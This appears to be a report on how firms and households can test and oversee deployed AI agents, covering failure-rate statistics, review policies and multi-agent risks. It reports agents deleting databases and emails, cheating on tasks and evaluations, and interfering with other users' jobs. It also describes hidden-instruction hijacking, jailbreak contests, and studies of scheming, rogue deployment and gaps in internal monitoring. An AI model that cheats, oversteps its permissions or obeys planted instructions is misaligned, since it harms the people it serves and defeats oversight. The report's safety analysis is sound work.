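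Liu's example is a warehouse operator with mobile robots at several sites. The operator would report the robots' hours, workers' hours on each kind of task, and safety incidents. A review might begin if the robots' hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu presents these thresholds as illustrations. Because Liu expects some companies to game whatever regulators measure, the proposal includes records that auditors can check. Costs would depend on the size and risk of the deployment, so a small trial would not face the same costs as a national rollout.

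Liu designed the scheme mainly to reveal effects on jobs, but hours and incidents together would also give a failure rate. Software would need a different unit, because an agent can run as 50 copies at once and its hours therefore mean little. A count of completed tasks and irreversible actions would be more informative. Large companies could produce such counts from their own logs. Regulators couldn't sensibly ask families to do the same, so figures for consumer agents would have to come from providers and would omit agents that run entirely on people's own computers.

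## Choosing and testing the assurance a deployment needs

Researchers publish failure rates for AI agents on test tasks, but those tasks may differ a good deal from the work a deployer has in mind. A deployer therefore has to gather its own evidence that an agent is good enough for the job. Such evidence amounts to assurance once someone has checked it. The earlier questions about supervision, harm and reporting lead to a procedure with six steps:

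1. Fix the agent's task and permissions.
2. Name the worst failure it could credibly cause.
3. Set a reliability target.
4. Decide how much of the work people will review.
5. Test the agent and its reviewers together.
6. Monitor the work, and test again after changes.

The target has to come before the test, because a firm that tests first will be tempted to settle for whatever the agent achieved.

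### Task, worst failure and target

A test result applies only to the job tested. If an agent drafts 1,000 invoices correctly and then gets permission to post them, the firm has no evidence about posting. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for assessing business agents, therefore begins with a written boundary: the tasks the agent may and may not do, the data and tools it can reach, and the people who may use it. Sure also wants a check immediately before an action takes effect. For example, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the instruction must not go out until the payment has the required approval. A log could not stop an unapproved payment because it would record the payment only after the money had gone.

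Tight permissions make an agent less useful, since someone else has to finish the job. But they limit what the agent can do even when the model behaves badly, a protection that a good test score can't guarantee.

A failure is credible if the agent's permissions allow it, even if its instructions forbid it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. PocketOS gave its agent a routine task, and the agent deleted the live database. Looking only at the task would not have revealed that risk, but checking what each stored credential could do might have.

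The target should reflect the harm failures cause, including to other people, so different failures need different targets. A wholesaler might accept the wrong account code on 3% of invoices, because its accountants can correct the entry later, but want fewer than 0.1% to be paid to the wrong supplier. An agent could meet a single target of 99% even if all its failures were payments to the wrong supplier.

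### How many trials a target needs

Suppose a firm tests an agent on n independent tasks and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n clean trials would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean trials | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures that rate would allow in 50,000 tasks a year |
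|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 2,500 |
| 299 | 1% | 500 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 50 |
| About 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

An agent that passes all 299 test tasks could still fail nearly 500 times a year. At the $20 per failure in the earlier example, 500 failures would cost $10,000, which the firm could easily absorb. If each failure instead sent $5,000 to the wrong supplier, the total would be $2.5 million.

The last row shows the limits of testing, because the firm would need three years' worth of trials without a failure to establish that the failure happens no more than once a year. If one such failure could ruin the firm, the firm should remove the permission that makes it possible, put a hard limit on that permission, or require a human decision before the agent uses it.

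A firm can allow one failure in the test, but it then needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the claim that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. It has to choose the number of trials in advance, because repeated attempts make a pass by luck more likely. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If the firm makes ten cosmetic changes and runs a new 299-trial test after each, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%.

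The calculation also assumes that whoever marks the trials spots every failure. If they miss half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2% rather than 1%.

### Choosing how much to review

Few agents will meet a demanding target alone. Reviewing all their work is expensive and tires the reviewers, while reviewing a random fifth misses most errors. A firm would do better to review the cases the agent is most likely to get wrong, if it can recognise them.

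*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing and testing the assurance a deployment needs, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). The method measures the agent and its reviewers as one system and looks for the cheapest review policy that meets a target. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers.

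The test covered 16 agents and 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical rule, answer yes, no or one of two forms of "can't tell", and state its confidence as a percentage. Under the review policy, the hospital would accept an answer if the agent's confidence reached a threshold and send it to a clinician otherwise.

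A low threshold saves clinicians' time but lets more errors through. For each threshold, the reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinicians get right.

Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. On one half, they looked for the threshold that sent the fewest cases to review while reaching the reliability target plus a margin of five percentage points. They then applied that threshold, unchanged, to the other half. An agent qualified only if the 95% lower bound on the system's reliability on this second half met the target.

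The margin is needed because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases usually does a little worse on the next. Across all the targets tested, 95% of the policies qualified with the margin, compared with 46% without it.

No clinician reviewed anything in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. With a target of 76%, they compared two agents that were almost equally accurate when working alone:

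| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| 95% lower bound | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Cases sent to review if reviewers are right 80% of the time | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| Cases sent to review if reviewers are always right | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The published rates imply that the policy accepted 264 of Sonnet 5's answers, of which about 221 were correct. If clinicians got 90% of the other 111 right, they would add about 100 correct answers, bringing the total to 321 out of 375, or 85.6%.

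GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. Over 50,000 such cases a year, that would mean 4,800 more reviews. A firm that compared only the two models' accuracy would have no reason to expect the extra reviews.

The gap is 27 points if reviewers are right 80% of the time and less than two points if they never make mistakes. The comparison also depends on how finely an agent grades its confidence. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence better predicted its errors. Yet Qwen sent 61.9% of cases to review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen had no usable threshold close to the target and had to overshoot it. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

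Two other results show why the final check on new cases is worthwhile. GLM-5.2 needed review on only 10.9% of cases, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target. It did not qualify because the lower bound of that estimate, 72.5%, was below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a clinician, which would leave a hospital with no benefit from using the agent.

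The amount of review needed also depends on the definition of success. About 22% of all runs had a serious flaw in how the agent reached its answer. When Chatrath and colleagues counted a correct answer with such a flaw as a failure, the review needed rose to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4.

A 76% target would be far too low for paying invoices, since it would allow 12,000 failures in 50,000 tasks. A higher target is hard to meet when reviewers make mistakes. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, none of these systems could get above 90%, and to reach 85%, every agent had to send more than nine cases in ten to review. A firm that wants 99% needs much better reviewers, a much better agent or an easier task.

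The version of READY that Chatrath and colleagues tested also requires the work to wait for a decision. It suits an agent that drafts invoices, but not one that emails customers directly, because an email can't be held for review after it is sent. When people step in during a task, they change what the agent does next, so the firm has to test the agent with them present instead of replaying old results.

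### Finding the difficult steps before deployment

A firm can learn where it will need reviewers before it buys an agent. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used a multinational company's purchasing records, from purchase order to payment, covering 251,734 cases and nearly 1.6 million events. They proposed sending a step to a person if the situation was rare in the records, if staff had followed it with many different actions, or if a lot of money was involved.

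Pal and Bhattacharya found more rare situations when they described each situation in more detail. When they used only the activity, such as recording an invoice, 3.2% of steps were choices with fewer than 1,000 past examples. When they added the type of item, its value, the invoice-checking rule and whether a person or software had acted, the share rose to 12.5%. A firm that has handled invoices for decades may therefore still have few precedents for a particular kind of expensive invoice.

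They also found a large difference between automating steps and automating whole purchases. Under one rule, 72.2% of steps could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of purchases could do so from start to finish. Under a stricter rule, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. One difficult step is enough to bring a person into a purchase, so a supplier's claim to automate most steps is a poor guide to how many purchases staff will still have to handle.

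Pal and Bhattacharya then simulated an agent that learned from the earlier 80% of cases and always chose the action staff had most often taken. On the later cases, under the looser rule, it matched the staff on 63.7% of the steps it took alone. It completed only 16.1% of purchases without a mismatch or human help.

Those results don't reliably predict how a modern agent would perform. The simulated agent could not read an invoice, and a mismatch may not be a mistake if two steps can happen in either order. The records are more useful for deciding where to keep people involved and what to test. Changes to approvals, delivery terms and prices were among the hardest steps to predict, so a firm could reserve them for people at first. Another 33 common situations accounted for only 13.4% of decisions but came up in 69.1% of purchases, so testing could concentrate on them.

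### Testing the reviewers too

A deployer can replace READY's assumption of 90% with a measurement. It can plant known errors in the reviewers' normal queue, count how many they catch, and remove the rest before any money moves. The reviewers should have their usual workload and not know which items are planted. The planted errors should also be rare, because people who expect one in every batch pay closer attention than usual.

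Suppose an agent drafts 50,000 invoices a year and makes mistakes on 4% of them, and clerks review every draft. If the clerks catch three quarters of the mistakes, 1% of invoices, or 500 a year, are still wrong. If the firm doubles the clerks' workload and they catch only half, the number rises to 1,000. Testing the agent alone wouldn't reveal the increase, because the agent hasn't changed.

The reviewers' score has a margin of error as well. If they catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% lower bound on their true catch rate is about 72%, and a cautious firm would use that figure. Planting errors takes work and may annoy staff, who could reasonably suspect that managers want to rank them. Reporting results for the whole team would help, since the aim is to learn how much work the team can check properly.

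### When a passed test stops applying

The sample-size formula assumes that future tasks resemble the test tasks, that trials are independent and that the agent stays the same. A new model breaks the last assumption, sometimes badly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

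The table combines rates from Gray Swan's own page with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
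| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a provider's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave. The scenarios gave agents an opportunity to cheat, so Grok 4.7's result doesn't mean it would cheat on half of a firm's invoices. Gray Swan also used only 25 scenarios, too few for the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% to mean much. But a firm that switches from a model near the top of the table to one near the bottom is effectively using a new agent, even if the product's name and screen stay the same.

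Cheating can also invalidate the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. An agent may appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. A deployer should therefore check the accounts or the customer's record after each trial, rather than rely on the agent's report that it finished.

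A sample from an ordinary month misses unusual cases such as year-end adjustments. Testing 300 invoices from one supplier is closer to running one trial than 300. Chatrath and colleagues treat repeated runs of one case as a single case, and recommend grouping cases that share a patient, customer or site. Small groups need their own samples. If 20 of 1,000 test claims are in Polish and the agent handles all 20 correctly, the failure rate for Polish claims could still be as high as 14%.

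The calculation is least reliable when adversaries are involved, because they look for inputs that make the agent fail. In a November 2026 contest run by Gray Swan, attackers broke the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. If attempts succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the first model within 231 attempts and the second within six. A fraudster with a script could make 231 attempts in about an hour. An agent that takes input from outsiders therefore needs testing by people who are trying to break it, and limits on what it can do when an attack succeeds.

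Chatrath and colleagues base the amount of retesting on what has changed. If the firm changes only its target or its estimate of the reviewers' accuracy, it can recalculate from the old results. If it changes its definition of success, it can grade the saved work again, provided the records are detailed enough. If the model, the tools or the kinds of case change materially, it needs to run the agent again.

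Between tests, the firm can check a random sample of the work that reviewers didn't see. Checking 299 tasks a month at $2 each would cost about $7,200 a year, and finding no errors in a month's sample would support an error rate below 1% for that month's work. Asking the provider for notice of model changes would also help, so the firm knows when to retest.

### What evidence from others can add

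A deployer doesn't have to produce all the evidence itself, but other people's evidence usually answers a different question.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's tests | How the model or product behaves on the provider's tasks | The deployer's data, permissions and reviewers |
| Deployer's tests | How often this agent and these reviewers fail at this job | Attacks and cases that the deployer didn't think of |
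| Outside audit | Whether someone independent can confirm the tests, permissions and records | Anything outside the audit's scope or after its date |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That an organisation has a system for managing its AI risks | Whether a particular agent works |
| Singapore's 2026 framework | What a responsible deployer should consider | Whether the deployer has done it, and how well |

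Providers' tests are the easiest evidence for a deployer to use, when they exist. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents in their index at the end of 2025, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than its underlying model. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and only three agents had documented third-party testing.

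| Product type | Usual autonomy level | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Business agent platforms | 1 to 2 during design, often 3 to 5 once deployed | 66% |

Developers had therefore published the least about the products that often act with the most autonomy. They may have run tests without publishing the results, and a large customer may be able to see those results under a confidentiality agreement, but a small firm or a household usually can't. Gray Swan's tracker, with 78 model reports, provides some of the missing information about models, but a model's score doesn't account for the tools and permissions that a deployer adds.

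An outside auditor can rerun a deployer's tests, inspect the agent's credentials and interview the people who approve its work. Auditors have less reason than the project's own team to want the agent to pass, although the firm that pays them may also decide what they examine. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot, which sells a platform for building business agents, had an outside company try to break into its product, but the researchers found no published method or results. Even a thorough test of this kind might not measure how often the agent updates the wrong customer's record.

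ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits for AI. A certificate is a useful sign that somebody will be in charge when an agent fails. But the standard sets no maximum failure rate, and two certified companies could run the same agent with very different permissions. In the index, 25 of the 30 agents had some documented compliance standard, usually about security or management, but more than half of the entries on safety were blank.

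Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly. These measures resemble the first steps of the procedure here, and a firm starting from nothing could use the framework as a checklist. Like the ISO standard, it leaves the firm to choose its own target and find out whether the agent meets it.

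### Three deployments

The limits and targets below are illustrative. A real deployer would adjust them to its own losses and to the harm it could do to others.

| | Wholesaler's invoice agent | Travel insurer's claims agent | Household's shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Drafts invoices; can't post them or change bank details | Pays claims up to $300; can't refuse a claim | Fills baskets; pays only after the owner confirms |
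| Worst credible failure | A clerk approves a forged invoice that the agent has drafted | Customers with valid claims get nothing | A malicious web page steers it to a fraudulent seller |
| Target | Below 0.1% of invoices paid wrongly | Below 1% of valid claims refused, in each main language | Below 0.1% of orders sent to fraudulent sellers |
| Human review | Approval of every draft; full check for new suppliers, large sums and doubtful matches | Every proposed refusal; a sample of payments | Confirmation of the seller, item and total |
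| Who runs the main test | The wholesaler, with its own invoices and clerks | The insurer, with past claims and hired attackers | The provider, before release and after each update |

The wholesaler is well placed to run its own test. At 50,000 invoices a year, about three weeks of records contain the 2,995 it needs, and its accountants have already worked out the right answer for most of them. It should add forged invoices and invoices for orders that never arrived, since ordinary weeks contain few of either. Microsoft's invoice agent doesn't compare invoices with purchase orders, so the test must also check whether the clerks do.

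If the agent pays an invalid claim, the insurer loses up to $300 and may find the mistake in its own accounts, but if the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer bears the loss and may never challenge the refusal. The insurer can have people decide every refusal at modest cost. If the agent proposes refusing 2,000 of 20,000 claims, reviewers see only a tenth of them. They should record their own decisions before seeing the agent's, at least on a sample, because otherwise they may simply agree with it.

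Customers can also learn to manipulate a claims agent. A $300 limit per claim doesn't help much if someone can submit 500 claims, so the insurer needs a daily limit for the whole system and an alert when many similar claims arrive. Both depend on the insurer's policies and payment software, which the model's provider has never seen.

A household can't run these tests because, at one order a week, 299 trials would take almost six years, and the provider would have changed the model many times by then. A provider with a million users could collect that many orders in minutes. It can also hire people to attack the agent, watch for a sudden rise in cancellations and withdraw a faulty update from everyone. So the provider has to do the testing, and the product has to be safe for someone who never opens the settings.

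That makes the defaults especially important. A shopping agent could start with a low spending limit, no access to saved bank details and a confirmation screen that shows the seller and the full price. Owners could relax these limits one at a time. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before checkout, while Perplexity's Comet went ahead once its user had given it a task. To limit approval fatigue, a provider can show confirmation screens only for new sellers, unusual amounts and purchases that the owner can't cancel.

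Business platforms more often leave such choices to the customer. Staufer and colleagues found that several offered guardrails as optional modules, and that HubSpot's agents asked for approval by default but could run without it when triggered by an event. This flexibility is reasonable for an insurer with a testing team, but much less so for the self-employed plumber. With three invoices a week, she would need nearly two years to complete 299 trials, so although she is a business customer, she depends on the provider's defaults as much as a household does.

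## Locating where assurance is weakest

Safe defaults protect people who can't test an agent themselves, but they don't help people harmed by someone else's agent. Three questions help find the gaps in any deployment. Can someone competent stop the agent? Can the people it harms find out and make a claim? Does anyone outside the firm or family learn of its failures? Assurance is weakest where more than one answer is no. The table gives answers for typical cases, but a particular firm or family may do better or worse.

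| Deployment | Can someone competent stop it? | Can those harmed find out and claim? | Does anyone outside learn of failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's approved coding agent | Yes: the employee can interrupt it | Mostly: the employer bears most losses and can inspect the files | Seldom: few coding errors trigger a report |
| Back-office invoice agent | Yes: a supervisor approves each invoice | Mostly: an unpaid supplier has a contract and will complain | Seldom: a wrong payment looks like any other entry |
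| Customer-facing agent | Yes: the firm restricts it and can switch it off | Partly: customers have a contract, but small sums deter claims | Partly: customers can complain publicly |
| Agent that screens applicants or tenants | Yes, but the firm has little reason to | No: a rejection looks the same whoever made it | No, in most cases: the victims can't tell what to report |
| Agents of several firms | Partly: each firm can stop only its own | Partly: each firm can usually claim only from its contract partner | No: even the firms hold only parts of the record |
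| Small firm's agent | Partly: the owner can, if they know how | Partly: customers can claim, but the firm may be unable to pay | Seldom: nobody has the job of reporting |
| Agent in unsanctioned use | No: the employer doesn't know it exists | No: the employer can't tell customers what it doesn't know | No: the employee has a reason to keep quiet |
| Consumer agent with narrow permissions | Yes: the owner confirms purchases, and the provider can withdraw it | Partly: the owner sees the bill but may have no claim | Partly: the provider can see patterns across users |
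| Consumer agent with broad account access | No: it can act before an untrained owner reacts | Partly: the owner notices missing emails, but other people may not know | No: the owner has no duty to report |
| AI company's strongest model, used internally | Partly: experts watch it, but their monitoring has had gaps | Partly: a company it attacks may not know whose agent it was | Partly: some laws require reports, mostly confidential |

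Businesses do best in the first column. They do much worse in the other two, particularly when an agent affects people outside the firm.

### When agents leave the firm

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote their August 2026 report for the Australian government. They consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. Companies rarely connected their agents on purpose. Agents in different departments interacted mostly by accident, when two worked on the same document or calendar. Reid and colleagues thank only ten people for these consultations in the acknowledgements, so the findings give only a rough picture of current practice and can't show how common anything is.

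Firms' internal checks keep many agents at the experimental stage, because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe in advance. Firms usually respond by narrowing what the agent can do until it fits an ordinary risk assessment. Reid and colleagues note that consumers avoid this delay because they approve their own use, whether they have accepted the risk or never considered it.

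The report mainly argues that a firm's control over a system depends on who governs the other agents in it. It distinguishes three levels.

| | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | Nobody governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A claims process inside one insurer | Sellers' agents on a marketplace | An agent dealing with strangers on the open web |
| Stopping an agent | The firm can shut down any of them | Each firm can stop its own, and the marketplace may suspend others | Nobody can compel the other side to stop |
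| Tracing a failure | One firm can keep all the logs | Each firm has its own logs, unless the rules require a shared one | The other agent may have no verifiable identity |
| Testing | The firm can test the whole system | Only a joint test covers the whole system | The firm can test its own agent against simulated opponents |
| Undoing a mistake | The firm can often restore an earlier state | Cancellation periods and dispute procedures may help | The firm depends on goodwill or the courts |

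At the second level, a firm loses direct control over the other side, though good rules can replace some of it. At the third, it loses those rules too, so it has to treat every other agent as potentially hostile and restrict what its own agent can do and how fast it can act. Even reputation becomes unreliable, because a hundred agents that recommend the same seller may all belong to one person. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

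A firm can also drop a level without deciding to. For instance, a retailer might do so when a shopper sends an agent to deal with the retailer's refund agent.

### An order that passes through three agents

Reid and colleagues describe a company whose agent is buying server hardware on a marketplace. A manager mistakenly authorises $20,000 instead of $10,000, and corrects the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Suppose the price is $16,000, and the supplier's agent immediately books a subcontractor's agent to assemble and deliver the machines.

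The buyer's agent no longer had permission to spend $16,000 when it made the first purchase, but the supplier's agent couldn't see that because the limit is stored in the buyer's own system. The subcontractor's agent, one step further from the buyer, may be able to confirm that the supplier placed an order, but not that anyone wanted the servers.

Each company's records cover only its own part of the transaction. The buyer's log contains the changed limit, the supplier's contains what looks like a valid order, and the subcontractor's contains a delivery job. Each log can be complete without showing the whole mistake. The firms may also use the same word differently. If the buyer's agent treats a deadline as the day of arrival and the supplier's agent treats it as the day of dispatch, an order sent on the deadline that arrives the next day will be late in the buyer's log and on time in the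 supplier's.

Responsibility is then hard to settle. The supplier accepted an order in good faith, and the subcontractor did the work and wants to be paid. The buyer has no contract with the subcontractor. Its practical remedy against the supplier is the marketplace's dispute process, but the machines may already be in transit.

Several precautions would help, but the buyer can take only the first entirely on its own. The buyer's agent could recheck its limit just before committing. The two agents could exchange a statement of the terms for a person to read, and the marketplace could allow a few hours for cancellation. Each firm could sign its records cryptographically, which would make later changes detectable but wouldn't prove that the original entries were true.

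Chains like this are still mostly hypothetical. Reid and colleagues report that agents from the software company Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. A salesperson who finds an order odd can call to ask about it. That informal check will disappear if suppliers automate their side too.

### Separate agents for separate people

Separate agents may fail to find a compromise even when everyone could gain from one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five leading models in 77 simulated scenarios in which several people wanted something scarce. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served everyone. In another, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. The table gives the results for two Claude models.

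| What people shared | Measure | One coordinator: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Separate agents: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| A queue for software changes | Share of the best achievable value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| A full clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% / 60% | 70% / 45% |

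With the computing budget, agents in larger teams often did nothing. In Sonnet 5's teams, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or fewer than two agents on average. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a buyer who looked only at the group's score might choose an agent that interferes with other users' jobs.

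Missing information didn't explain every failure. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams missed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips in which one person had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs that agent committed to the order before the message reached its working context.

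A simple technical rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages helped here. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with this rule, 73% of Opus 5's runs and 62% of Sonnet 5's honoured the request, compared with 46% and 30% when they reran the cases unchanged. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's teams to 95% across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%. Separate agents can therefore work well, at least when someone has the authority to set rules for all of them.

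Competing firms often lack such a person, and they won't give their confidential limits to a common coordinator. The experiments also differ from real commerce. Language models helped write the scenarios, Claude models judged consent and fabrication without a check against human judgements, and nobody could step in during a run. Repeating the tests after every update would be too expensive for most deployers, because one pass through 74 of the scenarios with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens (word fragments).

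### Small firms

A small firm can now get an agent without employing anyone who understands it. Reid and colleagues found that specialist suppliers serve companies with no technical staff, and that the major office suites put agents into everyday tools by default. Many standard controls, however, depend on having enough staff. For instance, large organisations require different people to start and approve an important payment, which a self-employed plumber working alone can't do.

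There is little direct evidence of how often small firms' agents fail. Even PocketOS, a software company, overlooked a dangerous credential, and a bakery or a dental practice would probably be less likely to find one in time.

Small firms have the advantage that an owner with a dozen invoices a month can read each one. The greater danger is in the setup: which accounts the agent can reach, whether a separate backup exists and who can revoke access. An outside IT contractor could check the setup once, at far less cost than reviewing the agent's daily work.

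### Unsanctioned use

Unapproved use of AI tools is common. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. Four months earlier, *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) put the share who use them at two thirds. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 66% of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. The questions differ, so the lower October figure doesn't show a decline. All three figures cover AI tools in general, and the share of workers with an unapproved agent is presumably smaller.

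Oversight looks even weaker when measured by the number of tools. Cawley (2026) reports that almost all AI tools now run with no oversight from IT. But this count is a poor measure of how much work goes through unsupervised tools. A company where everyone uses one approved assistant and a few people try 20 obscure products would also have mostly unsupervised tools.

Hale and Udinmwen both report the risk that workers paste confidential business and customer information into public services. An agent adds to this risk because it can also send, change or delete things. The IT department can't revoke the permissions of an agent it has never heard of, and the only person who could report a failure would have to admit to breaking the rules.

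Assurance may be weak among senior staff. According to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), top executives were nearly twice as likely as front-line staff to favour speed over security controls on AI. This preference doesn't show that executives break the rules. But they often have access to more sensitive files than their staff, and a company will struggle to enforce a rule its leaders regard as an obstacle.

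### People judged by someone else's agent

An employer that screens applicants with an agent may supervise it very well. The employer can inspect the agent's logs, adjust it or switch it off. The applicants can do none of this, and as the Workday case shows, they may not know whether software scored them.

An applicant who is wrongly rejected can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if other employers' agents make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure may not carry over to hiring, because screening applications differs from answering test questions and employers set different criteria. Still, an applicant whose unusual career confuses one employer's model has some reason to worry that the next employer's model will make the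 same mistake.

The employer is also unlikely to discover that its agent rejected a good candidate, because it can observe the work only of the people it hires. To find these errors, it would have to interview a sample of the people the agent turned down, which costs money and mainly benefits others.

### Consumer agents with access to everything

A shopping agent with a spending limit can waste some money, but an agent with access to its owner's email can often do far more harm, because other services send password resets there. It can also write to the owner's contacts, who never agreed to deal with it.

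Reid and colleagues mention that a director of alignment at Meta, whose field is making AI do what people intend, watched an OpenClaw agent delete all her emails. Expertise evidently doesn't help much once an agent has broad access and is working quickly. An email service that required confirmation before bulk deletions might have helped more.

Outsiders can also take over such an agent. The security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat channel and accept messages from an attacker. This demonstration doesn't show how often criminals succeed, but attempts are common. Researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions for agents on Moltbook within 72 hours. A company might notice an unfamiliar connection on its network, but a household usually has nobody watching for one.

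### AI companies' own agents

Companies that develop AI are the extreme case of business deployment. They use their strongest models before anyone else, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and for work that includes building the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and reports that governance of it appeared to be absent.

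Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, focus on two hypothetical dangers. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could gain access and resources while it automates research. A company could also gain, unobserved, enough power from automated research to threaten democratic institutions. Their proposed safeguards include tests for scheming before internal use, limits on which employees can use a system, a dedicated oversight board, disclosure to selected government agencies and joint emergency plans.

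Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that new Californian and New York laws now explicitly cover internal use. But the laws leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined. They require confidential summaries but not the underlying test data, and they provide no independent way to verify the summaries, whereas nuclear regulators have inspectors on site. Internal systems can also change continuously, so a quarterly summary may describe a system that no longer exists.

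Outsiders have begun to examine AI companies' internal agents, though at the companies' invitation. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, used models and information shared by AI companies to assess whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI was monitoring its internal agents as of July.

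A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the company's current system, whose layers are probes of the model's internal activity, a second model that reviews behaviour, automated investigations and finally a human response. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. This is real progress since 2025, and letting outsiders search for faults is more informative than any policy document. But the public still depends on companies to invite outsiders to do this, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a developer with far more expertise than an ordinary business has.

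### Are consumer agents the weaker point?

Consumer agents largely lack trained supervision, particularly the most permissive ones, and many people would consider them the greatest concern for that reason. When such a permissive agent runs on its owner's computer, there may be no provider that could withdraw it.

The argument is weaker on the other two questions. Unlike an applicant rejected by a business's agent, the owner of a consumer agent chose it and can usually see the damage it does. Business agents can also repeat one error on a large scale. If a screening agent wrongly rejected 2% of 50,000 applicants (an illustrative figure), 1,000 people would lose a chance at a job, and each would see only their own refusal. A flaw in a popular consumer agent could hurt as many people, but their complaints would at least go to the same provider.

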